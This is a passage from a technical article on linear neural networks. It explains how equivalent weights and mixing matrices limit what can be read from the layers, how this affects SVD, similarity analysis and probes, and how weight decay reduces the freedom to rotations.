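| 0 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 3 each |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When the product has rank 2, there is only one piece, and it is smooth. When the product has rank 1, there are two four-dimensional pieces, and they meet where both layers have rank 1. The same change occurs with single weights, where w₁w₂ = 1 describes a smooth curve but w₁w₂ = 0 describes two lines that cross at the origin. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that the whole set of equivalent weights is a smooth surface whenever the product has the highest rank the widths allow. With unequal widths, that surface can still contain several combinations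 of ranks. For example, in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, W₁ can have rank 1 or 2 when the product has rank 1.

The weights have the most freedom when the network always outputs zero. If either layer is zero, the other can be anything. The largest piece consists of pairs in which both layers have rank 1 and W₂ maps the direction that W₁ produces to zero. This piece has five dimensions, one more than we get by subtracting the product's four entries from the eight weights. Mixing the hidden layer accounts for only three of the five. The other two determine which input direction the hidden layer responds to and which output direction W₂ can produce, neither of which mixing changes.

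In deeper networks, the set of equivalent weights has many more pieces. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give the example of five weight matrices connecting layers of 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 units, with 163 weights in total. The weights whose product is zero form five pieces with 144 dimensions each and many pieces with fewer dimensions. If setting each of the product's 30 entries to zero removed one dimension, only 133 would remain. Rearranging the widths can change the number of weights but not the number of dimensions lost, which is 19 here.

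Bayesian methods penalise complex models. With large amounts of data, the penalty for an ordinary model is proportional to its number of parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi simplified an existing formula for deep linear networks and found that the penalty for these networks depends instead on the number of dimensions lost. A network with three layers of width 100 and a full-rank target therefore counts as a model with 10,000 parameters, although it has 30,000 weights. In the two-by-two case, the effective number of parameters is 4 for a target of rank 1 or 2 and 3 for the zero function.

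### Three meanings of "equivalent"

So far, we have called two sets of weights equivalent if they compute the same function on all inputs. Training cannot always enforce this, because it depends only on the data and the error, or loss. We could also call weights equivalent if they give the same outputs on the training data, or if they only have the same loss. As Zhao and colleagues explain, weights that compute the same function always give the same outputs on the training data, and weights that give the same outputs on that data always have the same loss, but neither statement holds in reverse.

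Different weights can have the same loss but produce different outputs. If the target is 1, the outputs 0.9 and 1.1 have the same squared error. Some losses depend on only part of the information in the output. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs, so rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss. In matrix completion, which Menon discusses, the task is to reconstruct a matrix from some of its entries. The loss depends only on those entries of the product matrix and their known values, so the other entries can take any value without changing the loss.

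Nguyen and Montúfar show that if a continuous family of changes to the weights preserves the loss for every possible data set, it also preserves the function. The result assumes that any two different predictions have different losses for at least one target. Squared error meets this condition. For example, predictions of 0.9 and 1.1 have the same loss when the target is 1, but different losses when the target is 2.

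For a single data set, the meanings of "equivalent" can also coincide at the minimum. Suppose the network minimises the squared error and its hidden layers are wide enough not to limit the rank of the product. If two optimal product matrices gave different outputs for some training input, their average would have a lower error than either, so neither would be optimal. All optimal weights therefore give the same outputs on the training data. If the training inputs also span the whole input space, as the eight corners do, those outputs determine the function everywhere. If they don't, optimal networks can still differ in how they treat the missing directions.

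### All optimal weights for two layers

Braun and colleagues derive a formula for all two-layer weights that minimise the squared error. Networks with these weights all produce the same outputs on the training data, but they can compute different functions.

Suppose a linear network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. The hidden unit computes w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂, and the output layer multiplies the result by w₂₁. The output for the training input is w₁₁w₂₁, so the error is zero whenever w₁₁w₂₁ = 1. The weight w₁₂ can take any value because x₂ is zero in the data. The solutions therefore form a curved surface, which extends the hyperbola w₁₁w₂₁ = 1 in the direction of w₁₂.

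Mixing multiplies w₁₁ and w₁₂ by the same number and divides w₂₁ by it, so it cannot change w₁₂ alone. If w₁₁ and w₂₁ are both 1, then w₁₂ = 0 and w₁₂ = 5 fit the data equally well. But for the new input (0, 1), the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 5.

In the general case, let L again be the matrix that least-squares regression would use to predict the target. If the data leave L partly undetermined, we choose the version that ignores unobserved input directions. Write its SVD as L = UDVᵀ, keeping only the r triples with nonzero strength. Braun and colleagues divide the input space into three parts. Relevant directions are those that L uses to predict the target. Irrelevant directions vary in the data but have no effect on the prediction, and unobserved directions never occur in the data. Let Pᵢ and Pᵤ be the projections onto the irrelevant and unobserved parts. The optimal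 weights are

W₁ = Q√D Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√D Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺).

The terms Q√D Vᵀ and U√D Q⁺ are the core, which carries out the task. Q can be any matrix with one row for each hidden unit, one column for each of the r learned components, and linearly independent columns. If the columns were dependent, the hidden layer would merge components that the output layer must separate. The matrix Q⁺ = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ satisfies Q⁺Q = I, so multiplying the two core terms gives U√D Q⁺Q√D Vᵀ = UDVᵀ = L. If all the matrices are square and have full rank, the other terms vanish and Q is an ordinary mixing matrix, as in Lindsey and Menon's theorem.

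Γ₁Pᵢ describes how the hidden layer responds to irrelevant inputs. These responses can overlap with the core, in which case they would leak into the output. The term Ψ prevents this by subtracting the interference, which it reads from other parts of the hidden layer. Its formula is

Ψ = −U√D Q⁺Γ₁Pᵢ[(I − QQ⁺)Γ₁Pᵢ]⁺,

where ⁺ again stands for the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix has when it is not invertible. The part before the bracket is the interference that would reach the output, and the bracket contains the responses outside the core, from which the output layer can reconstruct it.

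Γ₂Pᵤ describes the response to unobserved inputs. Γ₂ can be any matrix, because it doesn't affect the responses to the training inputs. The columns of H are the hidden responses to the training inputs, and HH⁺ projects onto the space they span. In the last term, Γ₃ contains the output layer's weights on the hidden directions orthogonal to that space. These weights can take any values, because the training inputs produce no activity along those directions.

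A small network can contain all of these terms. Suppose it has three inputs, three hidden units and one output, and the target is x₁. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ vary independently and x₃ is always zero. One optimal network has the hidden units

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 4x₃,

and the output h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃. The core carries x₁ through the first hidden unit. The irrelevant input x₂ interferes there, and the weight −1 on h₂ is the correction Ψ. The coefficients 2 and 4 belong to Γ₂, and the weight 5 belongs to Γ₃, because h₃ is zero for every training input. The output simplifies to x₁ + 22x₃, which equals x₁ on all the training data. Changing the free weights can replace 22 with any other number.

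The correction is possible only if h₂ or some other unit also responds to x₂. Braun and colleagues express this as a condition on ranks, requiring irrelevant inputs to occupy at least as many dimensions outside the core as inside it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose x₃ also varies independently in the data, and a network with two hidden units computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₃. One irrelevant dimension lies in the core and one outside it, so the ranks satisfy the condition, but no combination of h₁ and h₂ equals x₁. The exact requirement, which x₂ violates here, is that any irrelevant input with no effect outside the core must also have no effect inside it.

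The formula also assumes that the network has no bottleneck, so the hidden units must be at least as numerous as the inputs or the outputs. The three-two-three autoencoder fails this condition, but Baldi and Hornik's theorem covers it if the data vary in every direction. In that case, only the mixing matrix is free, because the two learned components fill the hidden layer, which then has no unused directions and cannot cancel interference from the third input. If we flattened the eight corners into the plane x₃ = 0, the encoder's two weights from the third input would also become free.

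## What can and cannot be read from the weights

A quantity measured in a network describes the learned function only if it is identifiable, meaning that it has the same value in all equivalent sets of weights. If a hidden unit's weight vector has length 3 in one set of weights and length 7 in an equivalent set, neither length is a property of the function.

A quantity fails this test if any two equivalent sets of weights give it different values. To show that it passes, we have to consider all equivalent weights. Where mixing connects them all, we only need to check that mixing leaves the quantity unchanged. Elsewhere, a quantity can pass that check and still fail the test. For example, mixing never changes the rank of the first layer, but we have already seen equivalent networks whose first layers are diag(1, 0) and I, with ranks 1 and 2.

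If a quantity has the same value for every set of layers with the same product matrix, we could in principle calculate it from that matrix without looking at the layers. The separate layers may contain a record of how training went, but they add no information about the function the network computes.

### Common measurements

The table applies the test to a two-layer network whose hidden width equals the rank of its product matrix, as in the three-two-three autoencoder. The first column allows every mixing matrix. The second allows just rotations, the only mixing matrices left under weight decay, as the next section explains. "Yes" means that the property is the same for all equivalent weights.

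| Quantity | Arbitrary mixing | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights | No | No |
| A unit's norm or importance ranking | No | No |
| Sparsity (the number of zero weights) | No | No |
| Angles between units' weight vectors | No | No |
| SVD of one layer | No | Strengths, and directions on the input or output side |
| Hidden similarity matrix | No | Yes |
| Spaces spanned by encoder rows and decoder columns | Yes | Yes |
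| Product matrix and its SVD | Yes | Yes |

The plain and mixed solutions for the autoencoder illustrate most of the entries in the first column. In the plain solution, the hidden units compute x₁ and x₂. Their weight vectors have length 1 and meet at a right angle, and four of the six encoder weights are zero. In the mixed solution, the units compute x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂. Their weight vectors have lengths √2 and √5 and meet at about 162 degrees, and only two weights are zero. The units' variances also change from 9 and 4 to 13 and 25, which reverses their ranking.

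The units' norms and angles do not survive in the second column, even though rotations preserve lengths and angles in the hidden layer. Those lengths and angles belong to the hidden responses, which are the columns of a table with one row per unit. The units' weight vectors are rows, and a rotation mixes them. Suppose an encoder has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating its hidden layer by 45 degrees turns them, up to sign, into (3, 1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2. Both now have length √5, no weight is zero, and the angle between them has shrunk from 90 degrees to 37. If the encoder's rows are perpendicular and equally long, they stay that way under any rotation. Even then, the ranking by variance is arbitrary, since in our autoencoder a 45-degree rotation gives both units variance 6.5 and a quarter turn reverses the order.

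Mixing only recombines the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, so it doesn't change the spaces they span. In our example, both always span the plane of the first two coordinates. This row of the table needs a correction for a wider hidden layer, where the encoder's rows must still span every input direction that the function uses but can also span directions that the decoder ignores.

The table's two columns have different entries for the hidden similarity matrix. If the columns of H are the hidden responses, this matrix is HᵀH, and mixing turns it into HᵀMᵀMH. The two are equal for all inputs only if MᵀM = I, which means M is a rotation. For the corners (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 1), the plain network's hidden responses are (3, 2) and (3, −2), with inner product 5. The mixed network's are (1, 1) and (5, −7), with inner product −2. The responses to the two inputs are somewhat similar in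 the plain network and slightly opposed in the mixed one, although both networks give the same output for each input.

### The SVD of a single layer

The SVD of the decoder need not recover the principal components, even though its output directions lie in the right plane and are sorted by strength. For the mixed solution, the decoder has the rows (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its singular values are (3 ± √5)/2, or about 2.62 and 0.38, and the stronger output direction is about (0.85, 0.53, 0). This is about 32 degrees away from the first principal component, (1, 0, 0).

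We can't detect the error from the result alone. Both the strengths and the directions come from M⁻¹, and we could make any direction in the plane come first by choosing an M⁻¹ that stretches along it. So although one strength is nearly seven times the other, this isn't evidence that the first direction matters more.

A 2018 paper by Plaut stated a theorem that the SVD of a trained linear autoencoder's decoder recovers the principal directions, and its experiments agreed. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues write in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) that this surprised them, because arbitrary mixing should have made the recovery impossible. They found in the code that the training had used weight decay, which the theorem left out. Plaut retracted the theorem after corresponding with them.

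One experiment compared three autoencoders with nine hidden units, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on the squared entries of the product matrix, and one with weight decay, which penalises the two layers separately. The decoder's output directions matched the principal directions, up to sign, only in the autoencoder trained with weight decay.

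This agrees with the second column of the table, where rotating the hidden layer changes only the hidden side of the decoder's SVD. But the result is useful only if the strengths differ. In the plain autoencoder with a rotated hidden layer, both decoder strengths equal 1, so the SVD does not determine unique directions in the plane. Weight decay also solves this problem by making the strengths unequal.

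### Two ways for components to go missing

In an ordinary regression task, mixing can obscure the components in the layers without removing them from the function. For example, a network can compute the matrix with rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.8, 0.6), from the introduction to the SVD, using an encoder with rows (1, 3) and (0.2, 3.6) and a decoder with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither layer resembles the learned components, but multiplying the decoder by the encoder gives the original matrix, and its SVD recovers the two triples, with strengths 3 and 1. This works for any mixing matrix as long as the strengths are different.

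In a linear autoencoder without a penalty, multiplying the layers and taking the SVD of the product cannot separate the components, because the best product matrix is a projection. Its nonzero singular values are all equal, as in the earlier example of diag(1, 1, 0).

Comparing two data sets shows that the information is absent. The first is the running example, with covariance matrix diag(9, 4, 1). The second has the covariance matrix with rows (6.5, 2.5, 0), (2.5, 6.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its variances along the principal components are also 9, 4 and 1, but the first two components lie along the diagonals (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The best product matrix is diag(1, 1, 0) for both, so nobody can tell from this function alone which data set the network learned from. An analysis of the weights can do better only by relying on traces of the training process; otherwise, the directions have to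 come from the data.

A penalty on the product matrix makes the components recoverable from the function again. Suppose we add the sum of the matrix's squared entries to the average squared error of the running example. The penalty shrinks the network's outputs, and it shrinks the weaker component more. A component with variance λ and strength w contributes λ(1 − w)² + w² to the loss, and this is smallest at w = λ/(λ + 1). The best product matrix is therefore diag(0.9, 0.8, 0), and its SVD gives the components in the right order.

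Noise can have the same effect. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each input coordinate of a denoising autoencoder adds exactly this penalty to its average error. The trained network's function then shows which directions varied most in the data, because it shrinks inputs least along those directions.

Kunin and colleagues tested the effect on 20-dimensional data with 10 hidden units. The SVD of the trained product matrix recovered the principal directions under the product penalty and under weight decay, but not without a penalty. The product penalty depends only on the product, so it leaves all the mixing in place, which is why the decoder's SVD failed under this penalty in the digit experiment. A network's function can therefore contain the principal directions even when its individual layers do not show them.

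### Hidden responses in the shape of an elephant

Braun and colleagues used a picture to show how much freedom mixing leaves in the hidden layer. Their network had to learn facts about 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each input was a random vector of 16 numbers representing one item, and the 31 outputs indicated which categories the item belonged to. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not furry.

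The network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, so its hidden-layer responses formed a 16-by-16 table. Braun and colleagues first chose an image of an elephant for this table. They then fitted an encoder that mapped each input to a column of the image, and a decoder that mapped each column to the correct output. Gradient descent on both layers removed the remaining error, and the hidden-layer responses still formed the image of an elephant.

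This is possible because 16 random vectors of 16 numbers are almost certainly linearly independent, and a linear encoder can map linearly independent inputs to any set of responses. The only restriction is that the responses must preserve every distinction the outputs require.

The elephant's similarity matrix was also highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call such hidden responses task-agnostic, meaning that their similarity matrix depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network has. They call responses task-specific if the training data alone determine that matrix.

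Two families of optimal networks in the study have task-specific hidden responses. One minimizes the sum of squared weights, and the other minimizes the sum of squared hidden responses and squared decoder weights. In both, the responses are determined up to a rotation. They look like noise when plotted unit by unit, but their similarity matrices show the hierarchy, with items more alike the closer they are in the tree. In the smallest-weight family, the matrix also reflects accidental similarities between the random inputs. A researcher who judged the three networks by their hidden units would probably pick the elephant network as the one with meaningful structure.

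### Comparing networks by their hidden responses

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, without interpreting single units. One method, linear predictivity, uses linear regression to predict one system's hidden responses from the other's. Another, representational similarity analysis, tests whether the same pairs of inputs are close together in both systems. Our two autoencoders show that mixing affects the two methods in opposite ways.

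Mixing does not affect linear predictivity. The mixed responses equal M times the plain ones, and a regression can find M, so the score is perfect. Rotations do not affect similarity analysis, but other mixing matrices do. In the plain network, the corners of our box give four distinct hidden responses. The responses to (3, 2, 1) and (−3, −2, 1) are about 7.2 apart, tied for the largest distance. In the mixed network, they are only 2.8 apart, the smallest distance. Over all six pairs of responses, the correlation between the distances in the two networks is about 0.09, so similarity analysis would show almost no relation between them, even though they compute exactly the same function.

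Braun and colleagues tested both methods on networks with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, trained on 4 random examples. They moved each network through its equivalent weights in a random walk of 100 steps. For weights restricted only by the product, each step added a little random noise to both layers, and further training then brought the error back to its minimum. For the two task-specific families, each step rotated the responses to the training inputs, and any other change to the weights had no effect on those responses.

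Linear predictivity scores were averaged over ten walks. Networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than networks with different functions. The type of solution affected the scores more. Task-agnostic responses predicted other networks' responses well even when the functions differed. The lowest scores among networks with the same function came from predicting task-agnostic responses from task-specific ones.

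The reason is the number of dimensions the responses occupy. The task has two outputs, so task-specific responses fill only two dimensions. Task-agnostic responses also carry inputs that the task doesn't need, and here they can fill four. Linear regression from four independent responses can fit any four targets, whatever function the other network computes. More examples would not remove the problem, because if a linear encoder preserves all of its input, every other linear network's hidden responses to the same inputs are linear functions of the encoder's responses. A high score then shows only that the encoder has preserved its input.

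The similarity scores for task-agnostic responses fluctuated unpredictably during the walks, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones. Scores between two task-specific networks stayed constant, consistent with the second column of the table. But they were imperfect when the networks came from different families, even with the same function, because each family has its own similarity matrix. Similarity analysis is therefore informative about function only if we know that the same condition leaves only rotations undetermined in both networks.

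These were small illustrative simulations, and Braun and colleagues say the exact results depend on the task and the settings. The failures don't depend on the settings, because they follow from the algebra. The opposite mistake is also possible, since two networks can have identical encoders, and so identical hidden responses, but different decoders and different functions.

### A fixed decoder stops working

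Neuroscientists have found that the neurons responding to a stimulus can change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. They call this representational drift. Braun and colleagues reproduced a simple version by fitting a linear decoder to a network's hidden responses at the start of a random walk and keeping it fixed. The decoder's error grew rapidly, although the network's output did not change.

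The network's own decoder changes together with the encoder, so it always undoes the current mixing, but an outside observer's decoder doesn't adjust in this way. If we fit a decoder to the plain autoencoder and apply it to the mixed one, the output is (x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + 2x₂, 0). The average squared error rises from 1 to 18, which is worse than the error of 14 from always outputting zero.

A fixed decoder can fail even when the mixing is restricted to rotations. If the two hidden units swap roles, the decoder exchanges x₁ and x₂, and the error is 27, but the similarity matrix doesn't change. A probe, a decoder that researchers fit to hidden responses to read out some piece of information, can therefore stop working although the similarity matrix stays constant.

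### Do trained networks wander?

The results so far describe what equivalent weights allow, but gradient descent doesn't choose among those weights at random. Braun and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no particular learning algorithm and doesn't address how a network would reach a given solution. Training may reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the equivalent weights, in which case quantities that fail the test in general could still be reliable in practice.

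For this objection to hold for a particular quantity, there must be evidence that separate training runs, with different starting weights and orders of examples, end at weights that agree on it. There must also be evidence that the agreement lasts if training continues, and that the conditions for it hold in the network being interpreted. A recognisable pattern in one trained network is not enough, because another run might not have produced it.

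Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one or a few examples at a time. They point out that in almost all the lowest-error solutions, the similarity matrices of the hidden layers are unrelated. But they prove that the noise in the updates favours solutions in which these matrices are the same up to scale for every pair of hidden layers, even when the layers come from networks of different widths and depths.

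The hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 shows where this preference comes from. If the targets are noisy, each example changes w₁ in proportion to w₂ and w₂ in proportion to w₁. The average squared size of the update is therefore proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is lowest on the hyperbola where the weights have equal size. Ziyin and Chuang model stochastic gradient descent as choosing the lowest-error weights with the smallest updates, which would leave only rotations and an overall scale undetermined.

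The theorem depends on many conditions, and Ziyin and Chuang list several ways it can fail. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, the starting weights continue to affect the result. Weight decay also leaves only rotations for a given data set, but it makes the similarity matrix depend on how the inputs are presented. The theorem requires hidden layers at least as wide as the rank of the target and errors that are independent of the inputs. The three-two-three autoencoder meets neither condition, because its two hidden units cannot match a target of rank 3 and its error is the input x₃.

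Even where the theorem holds, it leaves the rotation free, so it doesn't make single weights, sparsity or the ranking of units identifiable. Noise that removes some mixing can also keep the rotation changing. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies a linear network that learns to copy its input, with weight decay and a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. Training continues after the error has stopped falling. If a random update would raise the average error, a force pulls the weights back, but nothing opposes a rotation, so the hidden responses rotate in a random walk.

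They also calculated its speed. For n independent inputs with normal distributions of variance 1, learning rate η and weight decay γ, half the average squared angle turned per example, for each pair of hidden directions, is

η³γ⁴(n + 2)/(16(1 − γ)).

The high powers make the rotation speed extremely sensitive to the settings. With n = 10, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, values from a simulation, the formula implies that a typical rotation of one radian, or 57 degrees, takes about two trillion examples. If η and γ are both 0.1, it takes about six million. In the first case, an observer would see no wandering during any realistic training run. The current angle still wouldn't be meaningful, because a run with different starting weights would have stopped at a different one.

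Like weight decay, inputs that the network has learned to ignore can cause this motion. Pashakhanloo (2025) shows this in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, including for a linear autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer and nearly balanced weights. In our example, the error on each corner is the missing third coordinate. The decoder update is this error multiplied by the hidden responses, so every example pushes the decoder slightly out of the correct plane. The pushes cancel on average, but while the decoder is out of the plane, later updates also rotate the hidden layer a little, and this rotation would stop if x₃ were always zero.

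His formula gives a speed of about η³/4, by the same measure, for the variances 9, 4 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, a typical rotation of one radian takes roughly two million examples.

The weights of real networks may drift during training, but not freely. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found that the neurons most responsive to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar were still changing after two trillion tokens of training. In the one layer measured, the weights moved less than they would have in a free random walk. The study doesn't establish the cause. In the linear autoencoder the cause is known, and a quarter turn is enough to make the unit that responded to x₁ respond only to x₂, without changing the average output.

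## Weight decay and noisy weights: from arbitrary mixing to rotation

For a two-layer network, weight decay adds λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) to the average squared error, where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the penalty's strength. People use weight decay mainly because it often improves performance on new data. In a linear network, it also rules out every mixing matrix except rotations.

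### Stretching costs more than shrinking saves

The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 lie on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, and their squares add up to 2. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ raises the first square from 1 to 4 but lowers the second only from 1 to ¼. In general, multiplying w₁ by s and dividing w₂ by s gives a total of s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s is 1 or −1. The weight decay penalty is therefore smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two points of the hyperbola closest to the origin.

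The same trade-off applies to matrices. In the autoencoder solutions W₁ = MUᵀ and W₂ = UM⁻¹, the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared weights add up to ‖M‖² + ‖M⁻¹‖². If M has singular values s₁ and s₂, this total is

s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂².

The total is at least 4, and it equals 4 only if both singular values are 1, so that M is a rotation. The plain solution for the three-two-three autoencoder and all its rotated versions have a total of 4. The mixed solution computes the same function but has 7 in each layer, for a total of 14.

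### Encoder and decoder become transposes

A penalty on the weights also changes the product matrix, because shrinking the weights can lower the total loss even if it increases the error. Kunin and colleagues worked out the result for linear autoencoders under three losses: the squared error alone, the squared error plus λ‖W₂W₁‖², and the squared error with weight decay.

With one input, one hidden unit and one output, we can write down all the solutions. Let the input have variance 4 and let λ be 2. Without a penalty, the best weights form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. The penalty on the product moves the hyperbola towards the origin, to w₁w₂ = 2/3, but still leaves infinitely many solutions. Weight decay leaves only two, w₁ = w₂ = 0.707 and w₁ = w₂ = −0.707. As λ rises to 4, these two points converge to the origin, and for any larger λ the best network always outputs zero.

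In this small case, weight decay makes the two weights equal. Kunin and colleagues proved that with matrices, weight decay makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, W₁ = W₂ᵀ, at every critical point.

For the proof, let W be the product matrix, S the covariance matrix of the data and E = (I − W)S. The entries of E are the average products of each output's error with each input. Setting the gradients to zero gives two equations:

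W₂ᵀE = λW₁ and EW₁ᵀ = λW₂.

Suppose for now that E is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Transposing the second equation gives W₁E = λW₂ᵀ, and subtracting this from the first gives

(W₂ᵀ − W₁)(E + λI) = 0.

All eigenvalues of E + λI are at least λ, so this matrix is invertible and W₂ᵀ − W₁ must be zero. Without a penalty the argument fails, because E may not be invertible. In the running example, E is diag(0, 0, 1), which does not restrict the weights for the first two coordinates.

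We still have to show that E has the two properties. Multiplying the second equation on the right by W₂ᵀ gives SWᵀ = WSWᵀ + λW₂W₂ᵀ. The right side is symmetric, so SWᵀ equals its own transpose, WS, and E = S − WS is symmetric too. Rearranging the same equation gives

E = (I − W)S(I − W)ᵀ + λW₂W₂ᵀ,

and neither term on the right can have a negative eigenvalue.

The transposes make the rest of the solution easy to find. The product is now W₂W₂ᵀ, which is symmetric, and it satisfies WS = SW. By the argument from Baldi and Hornik's theorem, it must be diagonal in the basis of principal components. The second gradient equation then requires (1 − w)vw = λw for a component with variance v and strength w. So w is either zero or 1 − λ/v. The diagonal entries of W₂W₂ᵀ cannot be negative, so the network can keep only components whose variance exceeds the penalty. If both hidden units are in use, the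 weights are

W₂ = UDRᵀ and W₁ = RDUᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries √(1 − λ/v) and R is any rotation. At the minimum, the network keeps the leading components. Kunin and colleagues also showed that every other critical point is a saddle, so weight decay does not introduce bad minima in this network.

### Reading the components from the decoder

In the running example, with variances 9, 4 and 1 and a penalty of 2, the entries of D are √(7/9) = 0.882 and √(1/2) = 0.707. The next table compares the best weights under the three losses, all with λ = 2.

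| Penalty | Strengths of the product | Mixing that remains | Does the decoder's SVD give the components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | Any invertible matrix | No |
| On the product | 0.818 and 0.667 | Any invertible matrix | No |
| On each layer | 0.778 and 0.5 | Rotations | Yes |

Under weight decay, W₂ = UDRᵀ is already an SVD of the decoder. The output directions are the columns of U, which are the principal components, and the singular values are the entries of D. For example, if R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the decoder has the rows (0.624, 0.624), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Each column mixes the first two coordinates, so neither hidden unit represents a single component. But the first two rows are perpendicular, with lengths 0.882 and 0.707, so the SVD returns the first two axes in the right order.

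We can also compute the variances from the weights, because a decoder singular value d corresponds to a component with variance λ/(1 − d²). With λ = 2, squared singular values of 7/9 and 1/2 give variances of 2/(1 − 7/9) = 9 and 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4. Kunin and colleagues used this in an algorithm for principal component analysis that trains an autoencoder with weight decay, takes the SVD of its decoder and converts the singular values into variances. The SVD takes little computation because the decoder has only one column per hidden unit.

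This explains the observation that led to their work. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 hidden units on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The decoder's columns did not resemble the principal components, but its output directions matched them closely, though seven had the opposite sign. Plaut also trained an autoencoder with 36 hidden units on 11,788 colour photographs of birds, each made up of 196,608 numbers. This data set was too large to compare the recovered directions with the principal components directly, but the data were almost uncorrelated along those directions and their variances fell in order, as they should for principal components.

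The current version of Plaut's paper restates its earlier theorem as a hypothesis and notes that the proof was wrong. The hypothesis covers any decoder that minimises the squared error, so our mixed solution is a counterexample, because its decoder gives the wrong directions. Plaut mentions weight decay only as a beneficial addition that "penalizes unreasonable factorizations", but the method works because of weight decay.

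Kunin and colleagues also checked these formulas on their 20-dimensional data, with a penalty of 10. They tracked the distance between the encoder and the transposed decoder during training, and it shrank to zero only under weight decay. When they repeated the training with many values of λ, the strengths of the product fell on the predicted curves. In a version with two hidden units, they drew what the remaining mixing matrix does to a circle. Under weight decay the circle stayed a circle, as it does under any rotation, but under the other two losses it became an ellipse.

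Weight decay makes the components readable, but in the running example it raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.44, because the network now underestimates the two coordinates it keeps. A penalty of 0.01 would add less than 0.0001 to the error, but the decoder's singular values would then be 0.9994 and 0.9987. With values this close, a small remaining imperfection in the weights could rotate the directions the SVD recovers by a large angle.

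### The directions that stay flat

Weight decay still leaves many solutions, because R can be any rotation. We can write a slight mixing of k hidden units as M = I + εA, where A has k² entries. A splits into a symmetric part, which stretches the hidden space, and an antisymmetric part, which rotates it. With the penalty, the loss curves upwards along all k(k + 1)/2 independent stretches and stays flat along the k(k − 1)/2 independent rotations. With 20 hidden units, 210 of the 400 flat directions disappear and 190 remain. Our autoencoder goes from four flat directions to one, the angle by which we can rotate its two hidden units.

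Increasing uniform weight decay cannot remove the rotations, because they do not change the sum of squared weights. Removing them requires a rule that treats the hidden units differently. For example, *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) applies unequal penalties to the hidden units.

### Components that vanish

A penalty of 2 would remove a component of variance 1 even if the network had a spare hidden unit for it. Raising the penalty to 4 removes the second component of the running example, and raising it to 9 removes the first.

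Kunin and colleagues relate this cut-off to probabilistic PCA, which models data as a few hidden factors plus noise of equal variance in every direction. Probabilistic PCA discards any component whose variance is below that of the noise, since noise alone could have produced it. If the noise variance equals λ, probabilistic PCA and weight decay discard the same components, and both leave a rotation undetermined. A component missing from the weights may therefore still be present in the data, with variance too small to outweigh the penalty on the weights.

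Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) describe the cut-offs as phase transitions in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*. They found that, in linear networks trained to predict a target, raising the penalty removes the learned components one at a time. Each component shrinks smoothly to zero in networks with one hidden layer but drops to zero abruptly in deeper ones.

The jump occurs even when each layer is a single weight. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive the product that minimizes the loss when L weights should multiply to a number m and the penalty is λ/L times the sum of their squares. For a given product w, the penalty is smallest when all L weights are equal in size, so the loss for positive w is (m − w)² + λw^(2/L).

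If m = 3 and there are two weights, the best product is 3 − λ/2, which reaches zero at λ = 6. With three weights, the best product shrinks gradually to 1.5 as λ rises to about 5.15, then jumps to zero. At that value of λ, the products 1.5 and 0 have the same loss. Kamber and Parhi show that weight decay at any depth leaves a single best product matrix for almost every target matrix, and that such ties are the only exceptions.

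Depth also makes the origin a local minimum for any positive λ, even when it is far from the best solution. Near the origin, the product of three small weights is much smaller than their squares, so moving away from it raises the penalty more than it reduces the error. Training that starts too close to zero may therefore learn nothing, and Kawaguchi's theorem that linear networks have no bad local minima does not extend to deeper networks with weight decay.

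### Balanced weights at any depth

The transpose relation W₁ = W₂ᵀ is special to autoencoders. For other tasks, weight decay leads to balanced weights, which satisfy W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. In a deeper network, every pair of adjacent layers satisfies this condition.

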